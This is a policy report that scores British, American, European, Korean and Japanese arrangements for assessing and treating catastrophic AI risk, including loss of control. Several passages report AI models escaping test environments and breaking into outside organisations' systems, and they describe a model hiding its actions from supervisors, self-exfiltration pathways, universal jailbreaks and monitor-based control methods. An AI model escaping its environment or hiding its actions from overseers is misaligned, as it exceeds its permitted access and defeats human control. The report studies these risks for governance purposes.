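The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower". Its three pillars are investing in AI, spreading its benefits across the economy, and governing it. Near the end of the governance pillar, the government says it takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI) seriously. An AGI is non-aligned if it pursues aims that conflict with what people want.

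An earlier passage is more hesitant, and both sceptics and worried researchers could agree with parts of it. It notes that advanced AI has been predicted to be "about 20 years away" for decades, acknowledges that AGI may seem like science fiction, and says the government's first focus is existing systems. It then takes the "firm stance" that officials must watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer AI in a "human-aligned direction".

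The government turns the concern into promises in two of the third pillar's ten actions. In action 9, it promises to coordinate work across departments to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks", including by evaluating the technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure. In action 10, it promises to work with leading researchers and people in defence and national security "to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

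| Test | Action 9: assessing long-term risks | Action 10: preventing catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Pass: the Office for AI will coordinate | Partial: only the Office for AI's general duty to deliver the strategy |
| Defined task | Partial: two example activities but no required product | Fail: officials will "work with" others "to understand" |
| Money | Fail: no sum | Fail: no sum |
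| Deadline | Partial: six months for a related task, none for the assessment | Fail: "next 12 months and beyond" |
| Authority to act | Fail: coordination only | Fail: no power attached to the task |
| Measure of progress | Fail: none | Fail: none |
| Public reporting | Partial: a promise to report on the strategy in general | Partial: the same general promise |
| Trigger | Fail: none | Fail: none |

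Action 9 does better mainly because it has an owner. The strategy names the Office for AI, then the government team responsible for AI policy, in the same passage as the promise. The task is less clear, because evaluating officials' expertise would show how well the government could study the risk, not how large the risk is. The partial mark for a deadline comes from the strategy's summary of key actions. There, the government promises to set up "horizon scanning functions" (systematic monitoring for new developments) for AI safety within six months, or by about March 2022. It doesn't specify when officials must finish an assessment or who will read it.

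Action 10 commits the government only to understanding how to prevent catastrophe, though the word "prevent" makes it sound more forceful. A single meeting with defence researchers could satisfy it. In the summary of key actions, the promise is instead to work out which public-sector actions can "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". This wording leaves open whether officials were to look for ways to stop a disaster or for ways to keep developing AI without one.

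A more generous assessor could point out that security agencies already have powers. The strategy also mentions the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers intervene when a buyer wants to acquire a sensitive company. This gives them authority over who owns AI firms, but not over what the firms' systems might do. The government lists large sums it has already invested in AI, including £250 million for AI in the health service and the same for self-driving and connected vehicles, but none of the listed items is for assessing long-term risk. Even on the generous reading, neither action has a budget, a measure or a trigger.

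Both actions belong to the identification and assessment stages of the risk-management cycle. If officials had delivered them perfectly, Britain would have understood the danger better but not yet reduced it. That is a sensible way to start with a poorly understood risk, provided that somebody has to decide what comes next, but the strategy doesn't assign that decision to anyone.

The first action in the same list is a firmer promise. In early 2022, the Office for AI was to publish a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, on regulating AI. It missed that date, and by July the government was promising the paper towards the end of the year. The delay was easy to see because the strategy had specified a document and a date, whereas no one could tell whether action 10 was late.

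The strategy did include a plan to become more specific. The government promised "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage by the end of 2021 and said it would regularly publish a separate set of quantitative indicators. It also expected the AI Council, a group of outside experts who met quarterly, to hold it to account.

### What the July 2022 progress report covered

The government published its follow-up, the AI Action Plan, on 18 July 2022, more than six months late (UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022)). The plan mostly describes what departments had done. Under the third pillar, officials had published a transparency standard for government algorithms and a roadmap for AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. They had also announced a pilot of a technical standards hub, and the Ministry of Defence had set out how it would use AI responsibly.

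The government reports no progress on action 9 or action 10, and does not mention AGI, catastrophic risk or the horizon scanning due that spring. It does report on two security bodies. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was writing rules for its own use of AI, and the Ministry of Defence had opened a centre to speed up adoption. Both items concern how the state uses AI, not how it would cope with AI that people could no longer control.

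It also came without the promised indicators. The government said it was still "developing appropriate metrics" and collecting baseline data on the size of the British AI industry. Such data would help show whether the country was becoming an AI superpower, but they are irrelevant to either of the two actions.

The government also promised to update the Action Plan every year. Four updates should have appeared by September 2026, but the plan's official page (UK Government) still listed only the original publication of 18 July 2022. Officials may have published similar information under another title, but there is no sign of the promised yearly series.

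The British government can report progress on each action in a plan when it chooses to. In January 2025 it launched a separate programme, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and a year later it announced that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. The UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* update also links to a public dashboard that tracks each one. The figure of 38 is the government's own assessment and counts completed actions, not their effects. Even so, a reader can look up any of the 12 remaining actions and ask the minister about it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that when an MP asked in December 2025 about plans for a nationwide AI strategy across departments, the minister pointed to this newer programme.

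### Does silence mean that nothing happened?

A government may have acted on a risk without mentioning it in a public report, especially in security work. Officials might have assessed catastrophic AI risks in 2022 and kept the results secret, for example to avoid revealing to attackers which weaknesses worried them most. The Action Plan was also a summary and was not presented as complete. It omits action 8 too, an update to public guidance on AI ethics that nobody would have needed to keep secret.

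How much silence should count depends on how likely the report was to mention the work if it had taken place. Suppose a reader begins by thinking it 50% likely that officials carried out an action. If the report would have mentioned completed work 80% of the time, and never mentions work that did not happen, the probability after silence is

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

If secrecy meant that the report would have mentioned the work only 20% of the time, the chance that the work was done, given that the report doesn't mention it, is about 44%. The starting figures are invented, but they show why the same omission is stronger evidence about action 9 than about action 10. Action 9, a review of how many officials understand AI, is ordinary administration, and the government could have announced that it had done the review without revealing anything sensitive. Action 10, talks with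 defence researchers about catastrophe, is more likely to be kept secret.

Delivery is therefore "not shown" for both actions, with more doubt about action 9. The marks for the promises do not change, because they depend on what the government published in 2021. A secret budget or trigger might have existed, but the public could not have held anyone to it. Britain later created an AI Security Institute and published an analysis of long-term risks that covers AI, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, but neither shows what officials did in the first year.

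### Hard cases

Secret work can pass the tests if someone outside the responsible agency can check it. GAO found that the public strategy on weapons of mass destruction assigned only a few responsibilities. It had also read the classified version, which it said contained more relevant detail, though it did not reveal that detail. The auditors suggested that when a risk assessment is secret, the public version should at least describe it broadly. For AI, a government could publish the date of an assessment, the body that carried it out and the committee that has read it. Outsiders cannot check a minister's general assurance that work is under way.

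A company might voluntarily agree to let a public body test its models before release, and then do so every time. That is follow-through, and it should not rank below a legal duty that companies evade. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law does. But if the company stops cooperating, the public body cannot make it continue. A good record shows that the arrangement has worked so far, when keeping the promise may have been easy. The arrangement's value becomes clearer when a test would delay a profitable product.

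Some laws fall between a stated concern and a working commitment. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe it, relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. It partly meets the test for authority because officials can use these powers to embarrass a company.

A law that nobody enforces is the plainest case of policy–practice decoupling. Its text meets the criterion for authority and possibly the one for deadlines, but the record shows no enforcement. Such a law can be hard to recognise, because if a regulator has never fined anybody, companies may all be obeying, or the regulator may never have looked. The number of inspections helps to separate these explanations. A hundred inspections without a fine suggest compliance, at least if the inspectors are competent, but if there have been no inspections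 either, neglect is more likely. A law may also be waiting for later rules that spell out how it works, in which case the date for those rules is the deadline to watch.

People can easily mistake a funded body with no task for progress because it has a name, a director and an office. Hungary's strategy set a deadline of 30 October 2020 for creating a knowledge centre on AI regulation and ethics to "provide and coordinate a wide-ranging base of experts". That description doesn't specify what the experts must produce, so the government could meet the goal in full by assembling them. Britain's AI Security Institute has a clearer task, which another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament describes as building evidence on serious AI risks, including loss of control. Someone can check whether it has done that. The authority and trigger tests cover whether anyone has to act on the evidence, and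 a well-funded body can fail both.

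## Assessing the risk through national registers and testing institutes

British officials assess risks such as a pandemic or a national power cut by writing a scenario, scoring it and making a department responsible for it. The score affects how much planning follows. AI entered this system in 2023, two years after the National AI Strategy named the long-term risk of misaligned AI. Also in 2023, the government set up an institute to test advanced AI models, and several other countries followed. Registers and testing institutes belong mainly to the assessment step of the risk-management cycle, so their value depends on who has to act on their findings.

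### How Britain scores a national risk

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The *National Risk Register 2025* covers 89 acute risks, meaning distinct events that call for an emergency response. A department or other public body is responsible for each risk and has to assess it.

The owner starts with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event once officials have set aside highly unlikely variations. In the 2026 edition's pandemic scenario, for example, up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

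Next, the owner estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years if it is an accident or natural hazard. For attacks, the period is two years, because the threat from attackers can change much faster. Officials also weigh what the attackers intend, what they can do and how vulnerable their targets are. Finally, the owner rates seven kinds of impact, including harm to people, the economy and essential services, from 0 to 5 and combines the ratings into one score.

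| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each likelihood level is about five times as likely as the one below it, so one chart can show both very rare and fairly common events. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the estimates, and officials give each score a confidence rating.

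### What a score leads to

Every scored risk has a lead department. The UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) describes that department's duties. It must watch for new dangers in its field, assess them, try to prevent them, and write and test emergency plans. If an emergency happens, it leads the national response, though another department may take over the recovery. The lead department's most senior official answers to a minister, who answers to Parliament.

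The most severe risks get more attention. In its progress report on the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government (2025) reported that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, now shares the lead on emergencies that would affect the whole country, such as a pandemic. The Cabinet Office had written an internal plan for every risk rated catastrophic, with indicative thresholds for when it would take charge. Boards of officials review the preparations for these risks and can pass problems up to a committee of ministers. A risk also becomes a priority for national exercises if its estimated impact rises substantially.

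In a national power cut, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore electricity. Other departments would deal with the effects on hospitals, schools and so on, while the Cabinet Office coordinated them. This arrangement has a lead department, defined tasks and an event that triggers them, which Britain's 2021 promise on catastrophic AI risk mostly lacked.

However, a high score doesn't guarantee readiness. Successive registers ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks long before Covid-19. Until 2023 the planning scenario was an illness like influenza, and ministers have since acknowledged that the country was not as prepared as it should have been. The government also keeps its new plans for catastrophic risks internal, so outsiders can't check them.

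### Why loss of control is hard to score

Unlike flooding, loss of control has no record of past disasters to count, and a few years without one prove very little. If the yearly probability *p* were constant, the chance of *n* years without a catastrophe would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three quiet years would have less than a 5% chance of happening only if *p* were above

1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%.

A hundred years without an event would lower that ceiling to about 3%. This calculation is too simple for AI, because *p* probably changes as the systems become more capable.

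Smaller incidents have begun to provide some data. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had compromised three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes the Anthropic cases to a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. To use such cases to estimate the chance of a disaster, officials would need to know how many similar tests ended without an escape. They would also need to know how much more an AI system would have to do to cause mass harm, which is harder to determine.

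Experts disagree too widely for their opinions to fill the gap. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 reported agreement that the AI systems of the time could not undermine human control, but no agreement on when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. If one expert puts the chance of a given scenario at 0.1% over five years and another puts it at 12%, the first estimate scores 1 and the second scores 4. Their ordinary average is about 6%, which also scores 4. Their geometric mean, often used for estimates that differ by large multiples, is √(0.1 × 12) ≈ 1.1%, which scores 3. The score therefore depends on the choice of average.

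Some of this disagreement is about what "loss of control" covers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions include failures that already happen, while others require highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. Its *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) therefore distinguishes three degrees of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of the economic threshold that American agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is more severe still. An official could score these three degrees very differently, so a single score for "loss of control" would mean little.

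Loss of control may also lack a clear beginning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes pathways that range from an AI system rapidly copying itself out of its developer's control to a gradual loss of human influence. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, considers a gradual onset the most likely. A bank, for instance, might let an AI system approve small loans, then large ones, until no employee understood its decisions well enough to overrule them. This emergency would have no clear start date, so it would not fit the British register, which requires a distinct event with limits in time.

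It is also unclear which period officials should use. They would assess an attack over two years and an accident over five, but an AI system that resists being shut down could look like either. It looks like an attack if a criminal built it to resist, and more like an accident if it resists because its developers specified its goal badly.

Despite these difficulties, the government already scores some events that have no close precedent. The register includes a nuclear miscalculation between countries that are not British allies, and the pandemic scenario concerns a disease nobody has identified. In both cases officials choose one concrete scenario and accept that the estimate is uncertain. They could do the same for an AI agent that escapes a test and disrupts bank payments for a week. The finance ministry could estimate the cost with the scale it already uses and give the likelihood a low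 confidence rating. Gradual loss of control would still need a different method.

Scoring one scenario would leave out the most extreme outcomes. *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, a British government science paper from 2023, found insufficient evidence to rule out that future AI could threaten humanity's existence, but noted that many experts thought this highly unlikely. The reasonable worst case excludes highly unlikely variations, so officials who agreed with them would leave human extinction out of the scenario. If they included it, it would get a 5 for fatalities on the impact scale, the same score as any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths.

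### AI in the British registers, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 register was the first to include AI. It listed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* (2023) notes that the passage lacked a detailed assessment of how AI could threaten the country. The register referred to the 2021 strategy, but for its steps towards an AI-enabled economy, research and governance. It also repeated a promise to create a central team to identify and monitor AI risks.

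Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and called for a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track it, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed in 2023 UK National Risk Register* (2023). Jones later presented the 2026 register to Parliament as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister.

The 2025 register has a short passage on AI but no scored entry for it. Officials had moved chronic risks into a separate process because they found that estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that are systemic and lasting. That process produced the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which names 26 risks under seven themes, from biosecurity to the economy. For each risk, officials reviewed the evidence, considered possible futures, often in workshops, and mapped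 how it might worsen other risks, but they did not score it.

The entry on AI concentrates on the most capable general-purpose models. It covers many societal risks and explains how some of them would cause harm. For example, if businesses automate office work, fewer people may have jobs and income tax receipts may fall. The entry also covers fraud, disinformation, biased decisions, biological weapons and an international arms race. It warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but does not describe a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. On this point the document is less specific than the much shorter British strategy, which named that danger four years earlier.

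The entry also lists examples of mitigations, including the AI Security Institute and a laboratory for AI security research. Officials warn that the mitigations in the analysis "may not represent current government policy", so readers cannot treat them as commitments. The entry describes monitoring AI's influence on employment as crucial but does not assign it to a department or set a date. Ministers planned to publish a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament.

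The 2026 register, published on 14 July, lists 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. The government added several digital risks, such as attacks on water and data infrastructure, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* connects some of them with the rapid spread of AI. AI appears as a factor that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, and it remains a chronic risk. In a separate report on its resilience plans, the UK government (2026) discusses AI's effects on jobs and social trust, and promises to "continue to explore" the challenges.

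Five months before the 2026 edition, an MP asked whether it would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a reply on Parallel Parliament, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government kept all risks under review. He also pointed to the science department's AI risk register, which covers risks to defence, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

### The AI risk register that ministers describe

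The Central AI Risk Function, a team of officials and AI experts, has maintained the AI risk register since 2023. In early 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered an MP's question about how many risks the register contained. It gave no number but said it would begin publishing the register that spring. By December 2024 a new government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. That answer gave no date for publishing the register.

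The answer from February 2026 is therefore good evidence that officials have identified loss of control as a risk to the country. It doesn't show how they rated the risk, which department is responsible for it or how they chose to treat it.

The classifications in these documents lead to very different duties:

| Classification | Who must act | What the government expects |
|---|---|---|
| Acute risk | Lead department | Assess, prevent, plan, test the plan, respond and arrange recovery |
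| Acute risk with catastrophic impact | Lead department and Cabinet Office | All of that, plus an operational plan with thresholds |
| Chronic risk, including AI | Owners of acute risks | Show how the chronic risk affects their own risks |
| Entry in the AI risk register | Central AI Risk Function, with other departments | Identify, assess and prepare; ministers have described no deadline for any particular risk |

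Classifying a risk as chronic creates a limited duty. Whenever officials update the national register, the owner of each acute risk has to provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks interact with that risk. For example, the department that owns the risk of an attack on the water supply must consider how AI would help the attackers.

This works well for misuse of AI, because misuse makes a familiar event more likely or more severe, but less well when the AI system itself causes the emergency. If an escaped agent cut off water, existing plans for a water failure would probably apply, since the government prepares for the common effects of emergencies whatever their cause. Those plans would help get drinking water to people but would not necessarily include a way to stop the agent.

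If an emergency has no obvious lead department, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which to choose and coordinates the response in the meantime. In February 2026, an MP asked how the government coordinates preparations across departments for loss of control. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a reply published on Parallel Parliament that the AI Security Institute was researching the subject and that a project it runs would distribute up to £27 million for further research. The research is useful, but Narayan did not answer the MP's question, because he named no lead department or emergency plan.

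### The American assessment

US law requires the government to assess catastrophic AI risk. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of an annual defence bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats that could seriously set back or end human civilisation, including threats from emerging technologies. They had to report within a year and must report again every ten years. The act also calls for emergency planning and an exercise.

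The research organisation RAND wrote the assessment for the homeland security department and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The assessment covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. For AI, it considers both direct harm and the possibility that AI makes the other catastrophes more likely, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. It also considers human disempowerment, which is close to gradual loss of control.

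The act asks for estimates over the next 30 years, while the British register looks ahead no more than five. This can change how a rare risk looks. A hazard with a 0.2% chance in each five-year period sits at the bottom of the British likelihood scale. Over six such periods its chance is

1 − 0.998⁶ ≈ 1.2%.

The gap would be wider for a danger that grows as AI improves, because the first five years would be the safest, so a long horizon suits loss of control better. But ten years between reports is far too long for AI, and the American system would need more frequent updates to be much use to officials. A good assessment of AI would need the legal duty and longer horizon of the American system, along with Britain's frequent updates and its practice of tying a department to every scored risk.

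### Institutes that test AI models

A testing institute can provide some of the evidence that registers lack. It can measure what a model can do and how that changes from one model to the next, though it can't count past disasters either.

Britain's institute began in 2023 and is part of the science department. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models. Its forerunner, a government taskforce, started with £100 million. The US government put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate companies. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. Both countries renamed their institutes in 2025.

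Japan and Singapore placed their institutes elsewhere in 2024. Japan's is in a public agency that promotes information technology. Singapore gave the role to a Nanyang Technological University research centre that had started in 2022 with S$50 million for work on trustworthy technology in general. The institutes' funding figures cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

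Australia joined later, and *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (Lundie, 2025) describes its plan for an institute that would open in early 2026 and work alongside existing regulators.

| Country | Home of the institute | Who could act on its findings |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Science department | Developers, ministers and existing regulators |
| United States | Standards agency | Developers and other parts of government |
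| Japan | Public technology agency | Ministries, through a planned link to their own rules |
| Singapore | University research centre | Developers and the agencies that write AI guidance |
| Australia | Works alongside regulators | Existing regulators |

The Australian design brings testing closer to the regulators that can act on the results. Lundie expects the institute to help regulators test individual AI systems better. A regulator that can already take an unsafe medical device off the market could do the same with an AI product that fails such a test. This helps less with a general-purpose model, which may not fall under any one regulator until someone puts it to a particular use. Britain has the same problem. The government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the British institute's findings would inform existing regulators. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging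 AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* found that those regulators cannot test AI systems before release or prevent a release that poses unacceptable risks.

Even a well-funded institute needs access to the models. The British institute tests many models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, but in September 2026 it lost part of that access. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although it had let similar American bodies do so. Three weeks later the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so its access varied by model.

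By 12 October the Trump administration had changed its position, and Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The British public body with the most money for this work had depended on decisions by American companies and the American president, a problem more staff would not have solved.

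### After a worrying result

In January 2026 an MP asked what the British government could do, including whether it could delay or prohibit a model's release, if its institute found that the model posed a serious risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The minister, Narayan, replied in an answer published on Parallel Parliament that sectoral laws allow action against serious risks, but named no power to stop the release. One example was the Procurement Act, which can keep a risky supplier out of public contracts, such as those with hospitals, but would not prevent a terrorist from using the model.

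A committee of MPs examined the same problem later in the year. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The evidence also showed that developers set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. A company with a stricter threshold could therefore withhold a model that another company would release with the same test result.

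The US government has shown that it can influence who gets a model. Besides making the request in September, it had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit. This is much stronger than anything Britain has done. But the power lay with the White House rather than the testing institute, and limiting who may use a model is different from requiring its developer to fix it.

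In October 2026 Narayan told developers that they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. The government also said it would improve its response to incidents and consider new rules on reporting them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that these plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*). Narayan's statement was a request, and it left developers to decide what counted as adequate control.

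### Does testing count as risk management?

The best case for counting testing as risk management is that it can reduce risk. British testers look for ways around a model's safeguards and work with the developer to fix weaknesses before many people use it. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. Several generations of models later, they needed hours. The institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and the developers' own work may explain much of the improvement. But if a developer repairs a flaw because a public body found it, the testing has helped treat a risk.

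Besides testing, the British institute has a team that designs ways to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to evade its operators. In one method, a second AI system flags suspicious actions and a person checks them. Another team funds research into making AI systems follow human intentions. If developers adopt the results of this work, the chance of losing control should fall.

One reason to keep testers out of enforcement is that a developer may share more about an early model with scientists than with an inspector who can ban it. The institute's scientists can test whether a model helps someone to make a weapon, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how much of that risk the public should bear. The Commons committee accepted this point and wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the institute to provide evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce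 the limits.

Critics of the present arrangement reply that it works only while developers cooperate. Suppose one model in ten produces a worrying result, and developers fix or withhold the model in 80% of those cases. Then

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

of the tested models would still reach the public with a serious known danger. The figures are invented, but the remaining cases would probably not be a random selection. Developers have most reason to refuse when a fix would be expensive or when a rival is about to release a similar model. Voluntary testing could therefore prevent most of the harm from ordinary flaws and still fail when the stakes are highest.

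The critics have the better argument about severe risks. Testing covers assessment and, when the institute repeats it on new models, monitoring. It can also lead to treatment, but in Britain the developer decides whether to act on the results. Officials might therefore know before a release that the model was dangerous and have no way to stop it. The British government could keep the institute as it is and give another body the power to delay a release, as the Commons committee recommended.

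## Treating the risk through law, voluntary commitments and emergency plans

If a testing institute finds that a new AI model hides its actions from the people supervising it, a government can legally require the developer to reduce the danger, rely on a promise the developer has already made, or prepare officials to limit the damage if something goes wrong. Many governments use all three approaches to some extent.

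| Kind of treatment | Who must do what | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Developers must assess and reduce the risks that the law covers | A regulator | Orders, fines or removal from the market |
| Voluntary commitment | Developers do what they have promised | Mostly the developers, along with journalists and researchers | Bad publicity |
| Emergency plan | Officials warn people, coordinate the response and restore services | Those who run exercises and, after a disaster, inquiries | Criticism, usually too late to help |

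### The EU's duties on the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act puts basic duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the capacity to do harm across the European market. The law presumes that a model has this capacity if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that they must report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission says the dangers providers must address include loss of control,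 cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duties until August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed and Meta has not. The code lets each company write its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge them.

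Enforcement began in late August 2026 with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 instead gives the figure of 30 for the safety requests, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer questions about severe risks.

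The requests were not findings of wrongdoing, and the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. No public fine or recall had followed by early December. If a company's answers fall short, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and then demand that the company reduce the risk. In September, after AI agents broke out of test environments, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

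These powers are much stronger than those of Britain's testers, but few people are available to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that the unit can draw on. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Such an alert is close to the trigger that most national strategies lack, although the Commission may decide not to act on it.

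Ordinary people have less access to the process. The AI Office runs a complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously, but a hospital patient harmed by such a product can do neither.

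The law does not cover some societal risks, and its rules on others do not apply yet. The rules on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The EU postponed these rules in a package of amendments. The same package banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material from 2 December 2026. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI and deepfakes have had to be labelled, which is directly relevant to disinformation.

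The Act does not deal with mass job loss. It can require hiring systems to be fair, but a company that replaces its whole accounts department with AI breaks none of its rules. It also does little about the concentration of power in a few developers, and it exempts systems built only for military or national security use.

### South Korea's high threshold and Japan's requests

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to be ready to respond to safety incidents. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva, officials identify these systems by capability, effect on society and computing power, with a reference point of about 10²⁶ operations. That is ten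 times the EU's figure.

A threshold based on computing power also weakens over time, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 could be matched in 2029 with

10²⁶ ÷ 2³ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵.

It would then be as capable, and perhaps as dangerous, but far below the Korean threshold. If officials treat the figure as a firm minimum, they will have to keep lowering it.

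The Korean law covers more everyday uses. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, and it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. It sets no duties on job losses, and it exempts systems made solely for defence or national security. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. The law is in force, but the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which means until January 2027 at the earliest.

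Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance and publicity instead of penalties to get companies to cooperate with government policy. Ministries can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. The law mentions crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as dangers. It sets no threshold for advanced models and gives their developers no specific duty to guard against loss of control, so that risk is left to the government's AI plan and its testing institute.

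Japan and the European Union took different approaches in January 2026, when users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked the company to make improvements. The European Commission opened a formal investigation, which can lead to a fine, under a different law, the Digital Services Act. A request can be made more quickly, and it may be enough for a company that cares about its reputation.

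| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the most capable models | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents | Cooperate with government policy |
| Who checks | AI Office | Science ministry | Cabinet Office and other ministries |
| After a breach | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; restriction or recall | Order to correct the fault; fine of up to 30 million won after the grace period | Advice and publicity |
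| Risks it reaches | Loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Safety of the largest systems, high-impact decisions, undisclosed AI content | Crime, privacy and other rights |
| Main omissions | Mass job loss, military AI | Mass job loss, military AI, capable models below the threshold | Specific duties on loss of control or job loss |

### What companies promised in Seoul

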